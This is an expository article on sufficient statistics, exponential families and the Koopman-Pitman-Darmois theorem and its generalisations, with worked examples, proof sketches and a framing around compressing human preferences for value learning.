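# When compact summaries of a world exist, and what that means for learning human values

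## Sufficient statistics and exponential families

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data hold about some unknown quantity. The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in the early 1920s. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) wrote that the purpose of statistics is to replace a mass of figures too large for the mind to take in with a few quantities that contain as much as possible, "ideally the whole", of the relevant information.

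A computer that reasons about a steady stream of observations also cannot store and search all of them forever. The online essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* calls this the "agent compression problem". Some kinds of data, but not most, allow a summary that loses nothing and stays the same size however long the stream runs. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois (KPD) theorem of the 1930s shows that under its conditions only the exponential families, defined below, allow such a summary.

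That boundary matters to artificial intelligence researchers working on value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, behaviour or statements so that a machine can act on it. Developers often do this by training a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that scores outcomes as people would judge them. The data are a long record of human choices, and the unknown is what the people who made them value. If such records had a short sufficient statistic, a machine could store everything relevant about a person's preferences in a few numbers, which the person might even be able to check. Otherwise, every short summary of human preferences leaves something out.

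### What makes a statistic sufficient

A parameter is an unknown quantity, written θ, that picks out one probability distribution from a set of candidates. A statistic is any function of the data. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, illustrates the difference with a bent coin. The probability that it lands heads is a parameter, while the proportion of heads in a run of tosses is a statistic. Statisticians before Fisher used the same word for both, and Hand credits Fisher with separating them.

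The likelihood is the probability of the observed data x, written p(x | θ), treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed. It is not a probability distribution over θ, and only its relative size at different values of θ matters. Bayes' rule combines it with a prior, which is a distribution over θ chosen before seeing the data, to give the posterior, the distribution over θ afterwards:

P(θ | x) = P(θ) p(x | θ) / P(x)

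Fisher's notion of sufficiency applies to Bayesian inference, even though he rejected that way of reasoning, which his contemporaries called inverse probability. He called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the parameter θ. In the more precise definition used in modern textbooks, T(x) is sufficient if the distribution of the full data given T(x) does not depend on θ. For a Bayesian, this means that T(x) gives the same posterior as the full data, whatever the prior.

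Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets HHTHHHTHTH, which has seven heads and three tails. If θ is the probability of heads and the tosses are independent, this sequence has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. So does every other sequence with seven heads. There are 120 of them, so given a total of seven heads, each has probability 1/120 whether the coin is fair or biased. The order therefore carries no information about θ, and we can replace the sequence, which has 1,024 possible values, with the number of heads, which has eleven. Balakrishnan (2019) works through the three-toss version in *Intermediate Statistics* and also shows that keeping only the first toss discards evidence, because the probabilities of the remaining tosses still depend on θ.

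Checking the definition this way is tedious for larger problems. The Fisher-Neyman factorisation theorem supplies a shortcut: T is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = G(T(x), θ) · h(x)

where G depends on the data only through T, and h does not involve θ at all. The reason is short. In Bayes' rule, as Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, points out, h(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the posterior depends on T(x) alone. In the other direction, when the data are discrete and T is sufficient, one can take G to be the probability of the observed value of T, and h to be the probability of the full data given that value.

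For the ten tosses, G is θᵀ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of heads, and h is 1. With a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1, the posterior density after seven heads is 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which has a mean of 2/3. Someone who remembers only the number of heads, and not the sequence, gets the same posterior.

Normally distributed data, such as repeated measurements with bell-shaped errors, need two numbers. With unknown mean μ and unknown variance σ², the likelihood of n independent measurements is

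(2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−[Σxᵢ² − 2μΣxᵢ + nμ²] / 2σ²)

In a normal model with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the likelihood depends on the data only through the sum Σxᵢ and the sum of squares Σxᵢ², so that pair is sufficient. For example, the measurements 2, 4, 9 and the measurements 1, 6, 8 both have sum 15 and sum of squares 101, so under the normal model they support the same conclusions about μ and σ.

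How much to keep depends on what is already known and what one wants to find out. If σ is known, the sum of squares becomes part of h and the sum alone is enough. If σ is unknown, Dudley notes, the average is still the maximum likelihood estimate of μ, the value that makes the data most probable, but a full posterior for μ also requires the sum of squares.

An insufficient summary loses information, and Fisher measured the loss in one case. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had claimed that the best way to estimate the spread of a normal distribution was to average the absolute deviations from the mean. Fisher showed that the average squared deviation captures all the information in the sample about the spread and gives an estimate with 14 per cent greater weight. Someone using Eddington's formula would need about 14 per cent more observations to match it.

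Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the model. Seven heads out of ten is a sufficient summary if the tosses are independent and the coin never changes. If the coin wears as it is tossed, the order matters too, and someone who kept only the count can no longer check whether the coin changed.

### Minimal sufficiency and the posterior

The full data set is always a sufficient statistic, but it is useless as a summary. Lockhart's *STAT 801 Lecture 19* lists three sufficient statistics for normal data with variance 1 and unknown mean: the raw list of observations, the same list sorted by size, and the average. The average can be computed from either list but is not enough to recover either one. It is a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it cannot be compressed further without losing information about the mean.

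The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic in every problem. John Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) starts from this fact. The posterior is sufficient because a reasoner who remembers it but loses the data still has the same posterior. It is minimal because any sufficient statistic T gives, by definition, the same posterior as the full data, so the posterior can be computed from T.

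The posterior also contains the prior, which did not come from the data. To remove it, pick any reference value θ₀ and compare every other value with it:

log [P(θ | x) / P(θ₀ | x)] − log [P(θ) / P(θ₀)] = log [p(x | θ) / p(x | θ₀)]

The term P(x) cancels in the first ratio. Since the prior was fixed in advance, subtracting it loses no information, provided it gave every candidate value of θ nonzero weight. This leaves the log-likelihood ratio on the right, which for independent observations is a sum with one term per observation. Proofs of the KPD theorem rely on this property.

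For the coin, with θ₀ = 1/2 as the reference and T heads in ten tosses, the log-likelihood ratio is

T · log[θ / (1 − θ)] + 10 · log[2(1 − θ)]

With seven heads in ten flips, the log-likelihood ratio of θ = 0.7 to θ = 0.5 is about 0.82, so the data favour 0.7 over a fair coin by a factor of about 2.3. The count of heads, T, and the log-likelihood ratio as a function of θ can each be computed from the other, so T is minimal too. For normal data with variance 1 and reference mean 0, Lockhart obtains μΣxᵢ − nμ²/2. The sum of squares cancels because it does not depend on μ.

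Textbooks often turn this into a test, in which T is minimal sufficient if two data sets have the same value of T exactly when their likelihoods are proportional for every θ. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026) proved in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* that the test fails without further conditions. Changing a probability density at a single point doesn't change any probability. They take normal data and, for each θ, set the density to zero at one point that depends on θ. The entire data set then passes the test as minimal sufficient, although the sum is still sufficient. For a statistic already known to be sufficient, they fix the test by comparing likelihoods only at a countable set of parameter values. The coin and the ordinary normal density pass both the original test and the corrected one.

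### The exponential form

Lockhart warns that the statistic is the whole log-likelihood ratio function, not its value at one θ. *KPD is a weak obstruction* follows the textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who saw this as a great saving of effort, because a robot that keeps this one function never has to search its memory of past evidence again. But a function over a continuous range of θ has infinitely many values, and even though this statistic is minimal, specifying it may take as many numbers as there are observations.

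The coin escapes because the data enter its log-likelihood ratio through one number, T, which multiplies a fixed function of θ. Exponential families are the distributions for which something similar happens with any fixed number of terms. A set of distributions is an exponential family if every member has the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here g(x) is a list of k numbers computed from one observation, f(θ) is a list of k numbers computed from the parameter, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Z(θ) is whatever constant makes the total probability 1. The parameter and the data meet only in the product f(θ)·g(x). A single coin toss (the Bernoulli distribution, with x = 1 for heads and 0 for tails) and the normal distribution both fit, with h(x) = 1:

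| Distribution | g(x) | f(θ) | Z(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | x | log[θ / (1 − θ)] | 1 / (1 − θ) |
| Normal | (x, x²) | (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)) | σ√(2π) · exp(μ²/(2σ²)) |

Multiplying the densities of n independent observations adds their exponents:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = [h(x₁) ⋯ h(xₙ)] · exp(f(θ) · Σg(xᵢ)) / Z(θ)ⁿ

This is already a Fisher-Neyman factorisation, so the k totals in Σg(xᵢ) are sufficient for any sample size. The coin's total is the number of heads, and the normal distribution's totals are the sum and the sum of squares found earlier. A machine that learns from such data needs to store k running totals and a count of observations. For each new observation, it adds g(x) to the totals, increases the count by one and discards the observation. The memory it needs grows only with the number of digits in the totals and the count.

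The same exponential family can be written with different values of k, because redundant entries can always be added to the list. Recording both heads and tails for each toss, for example, gives g(x) = (x, 1 − x), where either entry determines the other because they add up to 1. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, shows that every exponential family has only one value of k once all such redundancies are removed from both f and g.

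### Three meanings of "compact"

A summary can be compact because it consists of few real numbers, takes few bits to store, or is easy for a person to understand. People arguing about compressing human values easily shift from one of these senses to another, but even in simple cases a summary can be compact in one sense and not in another.

Limiting a summary to a few real numbers is a real restriction only when the summary must vary smoothly with the data. Otherwise, one number can hold many. Dudley gives the standard trick, which alternates the digits of two numbers between 0 and 1, so that 0.1234 and 0.5678 become 0.15263748. The same trick packs a thousand measurements into a single number, but it compresses nothing, since all the digits are still there. A reader of Wentworth's post objected that such packing would make the KPD theorem false, and Wentworth replied that the proof assumes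 differentiability. The interleaving map is not even continuous, because a tiny change in one input, from just under 0.5 to 0.5, can make the packed number jump.

Counting the bits in a summary measures its size differently from counting the numbers in it. The number of heads in n tosses is always a single number, but it can take n + 1 values, so storing it takes 4 bits for ten tosses and 20 bits for a million. Conversely, a thousand yes-or-no answers are a thousand separate numbers, but they fit in the space of sixteen 64-bit numbers.

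The totals Σg(xᵢ) are a short summary only for someone who already has the function g, and g may be very complicated. A commenter made this point under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay whose thesis is that human motivation passes through a small number of narrow channels. Another reader had cited in support the finding that a language model's internal activity contains one or a few directions that track how good or bad something is. The commenter replied that such models probably have one or a few directions for "elephant" as well, and that nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number has meaning only inside a system that has already learned what an elephant is.

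Neither the number of bits nor the number of quantities in a summary determines whether it is legible, meaning that people can read, check and use it. A street map of a large city takes up millions of bits, yet visitors can use it on their first day. Hardly anyone could read an average off the interleaved number above, although it is a single quantity. In principle, ten outputs of a neural network might be a sufficient statistic for everything a person has ever chosen, and that person could look at the ten numbers and have no idea whether they were right.

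## The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

Fisher nearly stated the theorem. In a 1934 paper on likelihood, he derived the form a distribution must have for one number to summarise every sample from it, but he attached no importance to the form. Over the next two years, three mathematicians who knew Fisher's work published the result independently. Führer (2019) compares their papers in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*. Georges Darmois presented a note of less than two pages, without a proof, to the French Academy of Sciences on 8 April 1935. Bernard Koopman had submitted a paper to the American Mathematical Society three weeks earlier, but it appeared only in 1936. Edwin Pitman submitted his paper in June 1936.

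Darmois and Koopman assumed that each unknown parameter needs one summary number, while Pitman allowed the number of parameters and the number of summary numbers to differ. For example, a normal distribution whose standard deviation always equals its mean has only one unknown parameter, but a sufficient summary needs both the sum and the sum of squares. Pitman's derivation is informal, and later writers criticised its gaps. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, gave the careful proof, but wrote it out only for two parameters and three measurements, a case he considered "sufficiently illustrative".

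### Statement and proof

A modern version of the theorem concerns n measurements x₁, …, xₙ whose density p(x | θ) depends on an unknown θ. It has five conditions:

- The measurements are independent draws from one distribution.
- The density is positive on the same open interval for every θ, and zero elsewhere. The interval may be the whole line.
- For every θ, the density has a continuous derivative with respect to x.
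- Some sufficient statistic T consists of k real numbers, each with continuous derivatives with respect to the measurements.
- The sample is larger than the summary, so n > k.

Under these conditions the distributions form an exponential family with at most k terms in the exponent:

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + fᵣ(θ)gᵣ(x)) / Z(θ), where r ≤ k

The converse needs no new proof, since the totals Σg(xᵢ) are sufficient in every exponential family.

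To prove the theorem, we choose a reference value θ₀ and define the log-likelihood ratio of a single measurement as L(x, θ) = log [p(x | θ) / p(x | θ₀)]. We write L′(x, θ) for its derivative with respect to x.

The measurements are independent, so the log-likelihood ratio of the whole sample is the sum L(x₁, θ) + … + L(xₙ, θ). Because T is sufficient, this sum depends only on T and θ, by the Fisher-Neyman factorisation. So if the measurements change but T does not, the sum stays the same for every θ.

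Such changes always exist. Pick k + 1 of the measurements and hold the others still. T turns these k + 1 numbers smoothly into only k, so the measurements can move together along some curve without changing T. A hillside is the case k = 1. It has two coordinates but only one height, so a walker can follow a contour line. Suppose the measurements move along the curve at speeds v₁, …, vₖ₊₁, which are not all zero. The sum does not change, so its rate of change is zero:

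v₁L′(x₁, θ) + … + vₖ₊₁L′(xₖ₊₁, θ) = 0 for every θ

The speeds come from T, so they do not depend on θ. A few exceptional points, like the summit of the hill, may have no contour line through them. But ordinary points lie arbitrarily close to them, and the slopes are continuous, so the equation holds at the exceptional points too, for some choice of speeds.

For any k + 1 values of θ, the slopes form a square table with a row for each value of θ and a column for each measurement. By the equation above, the columns weighted by the speeds add up to zero. The table therefore has determinant zero, and so rank at most k, wherever in the interval the measurements lie.

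Among all such tables of any size, find the largest with a nonzero determinant. It has r rows, with r ≤ k. Fix its measurements and its parameter values θ₁, …, θᵣ. Adding a row for any other θ and a column for any other x gives a table whose determinant is zero. Expanding that determinant along the new column, and dividing by the nonzero determinant of the original table, gives

L′(x, θ) = f₁(θ)L′(x, θ₁) + … + fᵣ(θ)L′(x, θᵣ)

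The multipliers f come from the other columns, so they do not depend on x. Integrating over x adds a constant c(θ):

L(x, θ) = f₁(θ)L(x, θ₁) + … + fᵣ(θ)L(x, θᵣ) + c(θ)

Exponentiating both sides and multiplying by p(x | θ₀) gives the exponential form, with h(x) = p(x | θ₀), gⱼ(x) = L(x, θⱼ) and Z(θ) = exp(−c(θ)). This completes the proof.

Each function gⱼ is the log-likelihood ratio of one value θⱼ against θ₀. In an exponential family, someone who keeps the evidence for r well-chosen values of θ, and the number of measurements, can reconstruct the evidence for all the others. The argument uses no derivatives with respect to θ, although, as *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out, Pitman and Koopman both assumed densities differentiable in x and θ.

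When k = 1, the table has two rows and two columns, and a zero determinant means that the slopes for any two values of θ are in the same proportion at every x. Normal data with variance 1 satisfy this condition. With reference mean 0, L′(x, μ) is μ, so the slope for a mean of 1 is half the slope for a mean of 2 everywhere. The online discussion *is pitman koopman darmois theorem valid for discrete random variables* includes a short proof of the k = 1 case that Peter Bickel presented at Berkeley in 1964. Bickel divides the rate at which the slope changes with θ by the same rate at θ₀. This ratio depends only on T and θ, so x₁ and x₂ give the same value. Since x₁ can vary while x₂ stays fixed, the ratio cannot depend on either.

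### Data with no short summary

*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) gives the usual reading of the theorem, that outside the exponential families the dimension of any sufficient statistic increases with the sample size. For smooth statistics, the proof gives the stronger result that, outside these families, a sufficient statistic for n measurements needs at least n numbers, for every n.

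Suppose a lamp stands one metre from a long straight wall and flashes in random directions. The flashes that hit the wall land at points with a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails:

p(x | θ) = 1 / (π[1 + (x − θ)²])

Here θ is the lamp's position along the wall. With θ₀ = 0, the ratio of the slope for θ = 1 to the slope for θ = 2 is 1.25 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. Because the ratio changes with x, no single number that depends smoothly on the data is sufficient.

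In fact the likelihood retains every measurement. Apart from a constant, it is one divided by the product of the terms 1 + (xᵢ − θ)². That product is a polynomial in θ of degree 2n, and its complex roots are xᵢ ± √−1. A polynomial determines its roots, so anyone who has the likelihood function can recover all n measurements, though not the order in which they came. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list. The average, which is sufficient for normal data with known variance, is no more precise here than a single flash. (Some much shorter summaries lose little, as "Summaries that lose a little" explains.)

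Heavy tails are not the cause of the trouble, because a mixture of two ordinary bell curves behaves the same way. Suppose a blood test gives readings with distribution N(0,1), meaning normal with mean 0 and variance 1, for healthy people and N(3,1) for infected people. The unknown is w, the proportion of people who are infected. A reading from a random person has density

p(x | w) = (1 − w)φ(x) + wφ(x − 3)

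where φ is the density of N(0,1). Dividing the likelihood of n readings by its value at w = 0 gives

[1 + w(r₁ − 1)] · [1 + w(r₂ − 1)] ⋯ [1 + w(rₙ − 1)], with rᵢ = exp(3xᵢ − 4.5)

The number rᵢ measures how much more probable the reading is for an infected person than for a healthy one. The product is a polynomial in w with one factor for each reading. Its roots again determine all the values rᵢ, and therefore all the readings. (A reading of exactly 1.5 contributes a factor of 1 and no root, but the number of missing roots equals the number of such readings.) So even though only one proportion is unknown, an exact summary must be as long as the list of readings.

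An example with two readings shows how shorter summaries fail. If the readings are 0 and 3, the product is about 1 + 88w(1 − w). If they are 1.4 and 1.6, it is about 1 + 0.09w(1 − w). Both pairs have the same average, the same number of readings above 1.5 and the same maximum likelihood estimate, w = 1/2. But the first pair favours w = 1/2 over w = 0 by a factor of 23, and the second by a factor of 1.02, so none of these summaries is enough to determine how strong the evidence is.

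If a doctor had diagnosed each person with certainty, the number of infected people would be sufficient for w, just as the number of heads is in a series of coin tosses. Without the diagnoses, we lose this short summary. A reading of 1.8 means a 71 per cent chance of infection if half the population is infected, but only 11 per cent if one person in twenty is. We therefore can't classify each reading as "infected" or "healthy" when it arrives and then discard it, because the chance of infection depends on w, which we are using the readings to estimate.

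Data often come from hidden categories. A naturalist may record the sizes of birds without knowing their species, and an archivist may count words in documents without knowing their topics. Each category may follow a simple exponential family, with very few unknowns overall, but the observations follow a weighted average of the categories' distributions. The logarithm of that sum does not split into a fixed set of products f(θ)g(x), as the exponential form requires. So the observations may have no short exact summary, even when the world is simple to describe in terms of its categories.

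The statistician Persi Diaconis called this a kind of paradox. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret, and the theorem seems to rule this out unless nature follows special laws that nobody believes in. Cook, in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, describes two ways out that Diaconis suggested. The theorem does not apply to summaries that grow with the data, or to summaries that keep nearly all the information rather than all of it.

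### What each condition rules out

The condition n > k excludes a trivial case. Five measurements from any distribution can always be summarized by five numbers, because the list of measurements is itself a smooth sufficient statistic.

The more important requirement is a common support, which means that the density is positive on the same interval for every θ. Shorter statements of the theorem often omit it. For example, *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) describes exponential families as exactly the distributions whose sufficient statistics do not grow in dimension with the data. The uniform distribution on (0, θ) is a counterexample, and Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) use it in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* to show that the theorem fails without a fixed support. The likelihood of n uniform measurements is 1/θⁿ when θ is at least as large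 as the largest measurement, and zero otherwise. After the measurements 2, 9 and 4, it is 1/θ³ for θ ≥ 9. The maximum is therefore sufficient for any sample size, and a machine can update it by comparing each new measurement with the largest so far. But the uniform distributions are not an exponential family, because the factor exp(f(θ)·g(x)) in an exponential family is never zero, so changing θ cannot change which values of x are possible.

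Pitman had already studied such cases in 1936. As Führer recounts, when the density has an exponential shape and its lower limit also moves with θ, the minimum and one running total are together sufficient. If both limits move and the density carries no other information about θ, the minimum and maximum are enough. Cutting off a distribution at fixed limits leaves the same summary sufficient, because only Z(θ) changes.

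Gaps in the support have a milder effect. If the density is positive on two separate intervals, the constant c(θ) in the last step of the proof may differ between them. The family is still exponential, but it may need an extra term that counts the measurements in one of the intervals. *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces* (Denny, 1970) extended the one-number theorem beyond the real line to suitable spaces in which an unbroken path joins any two points.

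Without identical distributions, short summaries can exist for trivial reasons. If the first measurement has a Cauchy distribution centered at θ and all later ones are noise unrelated to θ, the first remains sufficient however many follow. Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra proved a version of the theorem in 1963 for independent measurements with different densities, under further conditions that rule out such cases. Trivial summaries can also exist without independence. If each later measurement is the previous one plus fresh noise, the first is again sufficient. The section "Worlds whose parts depend on one another" covers dependence in general.

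Requiring the statistic to be smooth rules out the digit-interleaving trick. Continuity would also rule it out, and the theorem is often stated with only that requirement. But Izzo (2015) proved in *Existence of continuous functions that are one-to-one almost everywhere* that a continuous function can pack many numbers into one and still give different outputs for different inputs, except on a set of measure zero. Such a set has probability zero when the data have a density, so this function is sufficient for every family of distributions with densities.

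Koopman's theorem requires the statistic only to be continuous, which is enough because his definition of sufficiency is stricter than the usual modern one. He required the likelihoods of any two samples with the same value of the statistic to be proportional, with no exceptions. The modern definition allows exceptions of total probability zero, so under it the theorem needs a stronger condition on the statistic than continuity.

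Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, showed that a family is exponential if it has a single-number summary of two or more measurements that is both sufficient and locally Lipschitz. Locally Lipschitz means that near any given sample, a small change in the data changes the summary by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The distributions must have positive densities across the whole line, except on sets of measure zero, but the densities need not be continuous.

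In 1951, Evgenij Dynkin tried to prove a version of the theorem that does not depend on the dimension of the summary. Under his theorem, a family is exponential if its densities have continuous derivatives and some sufficient statistic discards more than the order of the measurements. Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, showed that this fails for densities that are only Lipschitz, and so may have kinks, even if the statistic is continuous and minimal. Dynkin's own argument also rests on a theorem that Lawrence Brown found in 1964 to be invalid under its stated hypotheses, as Tan explains in *A Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on Necessary and Sufficient Statistics*.

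Some compression can occur without an exponential family. For example, a family may have the exponential form for readings below 10 and a complicated form above 10. Samples that lie entirely below 10 then compress to a few totals, while others need a full list of their high readings. The theorem proved above rules out this case by assuming a smooth summary of k numbers for all samples, including those with many high readings.

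Counts and other discrete data have no derivatives, so they need a different condition. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (1960) replaced small changes in the data with jumps between permitted values, but still assumed that certain equations have solutions. Erling Andersen proved a version for one-number summaries in 1970. Suppose that changing one observation from a to b moves the summary from s to t. Andersen required that every possible value of the summary between s and t also arise by changing that observation to something between a and b. This condition is a discrete substitute for continuity, and it implies that the distributions form an exponential family with one term.

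Andersen also gave an example that shows why some such condition is necessary. For observations that are whole numbers, zero or more, take

T = 1/(1 + πx₁) + … + 1/(1 + πxₙ)

Two samples of the same size have the same T only if one is a reordering of the other. This is because π is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so two such sums that are equal at π must stay equal when any other number replaces π, which forces their terms to match. T therefore determines the whole sample except its order, and is sufficient for every distribution on the whole numbers. But T violates Andersen's condition. Changing the sample from (1, 9) to (1, 10) moves T from 0.2756 to 0.2723 and skips 0.2746, the value for (2, 2), because there is no whole number between 9 and 10.

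Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, avoided conditions on the statistic by asking which samples it can map to the same value. The result covers families of distributions that give positive probability to every point of a countable set, such as the whole numbers. If such a family is not exponential, there is an infinite collection of samples of size n, the same for every sufficient statistic, within which the statistic distinguishes any two samples that differ in more than order. This is perhaps the most direct form of the theorem for a reader interested in memory, because it concerns which data a machine can discard rather than how many numbers it needs to store the rest.

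### When the number of outcomes or hypotheses is finite

If an observation has only k possible outcomes, the number of times each has occurred is always sufficient. The k counts add up to n, so any k − 1 of them determine the last. For rolls of a die, five counts and the number of rolls are enough, no matter how the probabilities of the six faces depend on θ. *Divergences Induced by the Cumulant and Partition Functions of Exponential Families* notes that distributions on a finite set of outcomes form an exponential family. To see this, let gⱼ(x) be 1 if x is outcome j and 0 otherwise, and let fⱼ(θ) be the logarithm of the probability of outcome j.

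Every observation in a digital computer has finitely many possible values, so in principle this applies to all of them. If the positions of the lamp's flashes are rounded to the nearest hundredth of a metre, and all lie within a kilometre of the origin, there are 200,001 possible values. A table of 200,000 free counts is then sufficient, even though the exact positions have no summary of fixed size. But the table is shorter than a list of the positions only when there are a great many flashes, and for richer observations it is useless. A black-and-white image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10²³⁶, so no collection of images will ever be large enough to make a full table of counts shorter than a list of the images.

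A finite set of hypotheses also guarantees a bounded summary, this time whatever the observations are like. Suppose θ has m candidate values, and all of them give positive density to the same observations. Choose one as the reference and keep a running total of the log-likelihood ratio of each of the others. These m − 1 totals determine the posterior for any prior, so they are sufficient. If the lamp must be at either 0 or 5, one total is enough, even for Cauchy data:

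Σ log [(1 + xᵢ²) / (1 + (xᵢ − 5)²)]

In the blood-test example, if the infected proportion must be a multiple of 10 per cent from 0 to 100, ten totals are enough. With steps of a thousandth of one per cent, there are 100,001 candidates and 100,000 totals, so anyone with fewer readings than that would do better to keep the readings. Complicated hypotheses can require far more totals. A neural network with a million adjustable weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If each setting is a hypothesis, the summary has bounded size, but no machine could store it.

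A bounded summary can therefore still be large. Structure in the log-likelihood ratios makes a summary small. For example, a questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, so 1,023 free counts are always sufficient. If the answers are independent, and each question has its own unknown probability of a "yes", the ten counts of "yes" answers, one per question, are sufficient. If any answer may depend on any combination of the others, all 1,023 counts may be necessary.

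## Worlds whose parts depend on one another

The KPD theorem concerns independent draws from one distribution, and few environments supply those. Today's temperature depends on yesterday's, and people's choices depend on what their friends chose. Dependence does not rule out short summaries, however. Suppose each day's temperature, measured as a deviation from the seasonal average, is θ times the previous day's deviation plus fresh normal noise with variance 1. Given the first day, the log-likelihood is, apart from terms without θ,

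θ · Σxₜ₋₁xₜ − (θ²/2) · Σxₜ₋₁²

Two running totals are therefore sufficient for a record of any length. If the deviations are 4, 2, 3 and 1, the totals are 17 and 29, and the most likely value of θ is 17/29, or about 0.59.

The days are not independent, but the data and the parameter still appear together only in a fixed number of products, as in an exponential family. Three theorems in Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, known together as generalized KPD, show that if variables interact sparsely and a short exact summary of them exists, most of the variables must have the exponential form.

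### Independent measurements with different distributions

The simplest of the three theorems keeps independence but lets every variable have its own distribution. Wentworth's illustration is a group of scientists who estimate the same physical constants from many different experiments. If some D numbers are sufficient for θ, the density must have the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ) · Σgᵢ(xᵢ)) · R(x, θ) / Z(θ)

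The sum runs over the ordinary variables, and h(x) is the product of their densities at a reference value θ₀. The lists f(θ) and gᵢ(xᵢ) have at most D entries. R(x, θ) is the product of the densities p(xᵢ | θ) of the remaining variables, which Wentworth calls exceptions. There are at most D exceptions, and they may depend on θ in any way.

For example, suppose many thermometers measure one temperature θ, each with normal errors of known variance. Each reading is divided by its variance and added to a single total. A reading of 20.3 with variance 0.25 adds 81.2, and a reading of 21 with variance 1 adds 21. If another thermometer is faulty and its errors have a Cauchy distribution, its reading can't be combined into the total, so a sufficient summary has to store it separately. Ten such thermometers would require ten extra numbers.

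The proof begins like the proof for identical draws. Anyone who has the D-number summary G(x) can compute the posterior, and from it the log-likelihood ratio, which for independent variables is a sum:

F(G(x)) = L₁(x₁, θ) + … + Lₙ(xₙ, θ), for every θ

Here Lᵢ(xᵢ, θ) = log [p(xᵢ | θ) / p(xᵢ | θ₀)]. Wentworth calls this an additive summary equation. Each term on the right side involves few variables, and the left side requires their sum to depend on the variables only through D numbers.

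To solve the equation, we use the table of slopes from the earlier proof, with a row for each value of θ and a column for each variable. It again has rank at most D. We choose a data set that maximizes the rank, and call that rank r. Some r columns are then linearly independent, and B is the set of variables for those columns.

When the variables in B are fixed and all the others vary, the r columns do not change, because each depends only on its own variable. Every other column must remain a combination of these r columns, since otherwise the rank would exceed its maximum. The slopes of the variables outside B therefore stay in one r-dimensional space, and integrating them gives f(θ)·gᵢ(xᵢ) plus a constant for each variable. The variables in B are exceptions because the argument fixes them, so it does not show how the likelihood behaves when they vary.

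The theorem shows that a distribution with a summary of D numbers must have this form. It does not prove the converse, because a distribution with this form may need up to 2D numbers, D totals and D exceptional readings. Wentworth regards this gap as unimportant when there are far more than D variables. Choosing the exceptions more carefully closes it. A theorem about linearly independent sets, proved by Richard Rado in 1942, implies that the exceptions can always be chosen so that they and the totals together number at most D.

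With 10,000 independent variables and D = 5, at least 9,995 of the variables must have the exponential form. If there are five exceptions, the other 9,995 contain no information about θ, because the readings of those five already fill the summary.

The exceptions disappear when the variables are identically distributed as well as independent. As long as D is smaller than n, at least one variable is ordinary. Swapping it with an exception leaves the distribution unchanged, so the exception must also have the exponential form, with the same function g. The factor R(x, θ) then drops out of the formula, which leaves the theorem of the previous section. Wentworth hopes that other symmetries, such as that of a chain whose rule is the same every day, will remove exceptions in the same way. The post contains no theorem for those cases.

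All three theorems need a smooth summary and a density that is positive on the same set for every θ. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* omitted the second condition; a reader pointed this out, and Wentworth accepted the correction.

### Bayes nets and Markov blankets

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow runs from a parent to its child. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt a neighbour to phone. The alarm has two parents, the burglary and the earthquake, and one child, the phone call. Once we know whether the alarm rang, knowing whether there was a burglary or an earthquake doesn't help us predict whether the neighbour will phone.

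The University of Crete's *Undirected Graphical Models* gives the general rule, which is that every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The joint distribution is therefore a product with one factor for each variable:

p(x | θ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁, θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | parents of xₙ, θ)

A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once the values in the blanket are known, the rest of the network adds no information about the variable. The children's other parents are included because they are alternative explanations for the children's values. For example, suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. If the alarm rang, a burglary is less likely if there was an earthquake than if there wasn't.

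Wentworth's most general theorem applies to data from such a network. If D numbers are sufficient for θ, then

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ) · Σgᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ)) · R(x, θ) / Z(θ)

where h and R are now products of the conditional densities p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ, θ), taken at θ₀ for the ordinary variables and at θ for the exceptions. The temperature record at the start of this section has this form with no exceptions. Each day's parent is the day before, f(θ) is (θ, −θ²/2), and gᵢ is the pair (xₜ₋₁xₜ, xₜ₋₁²).

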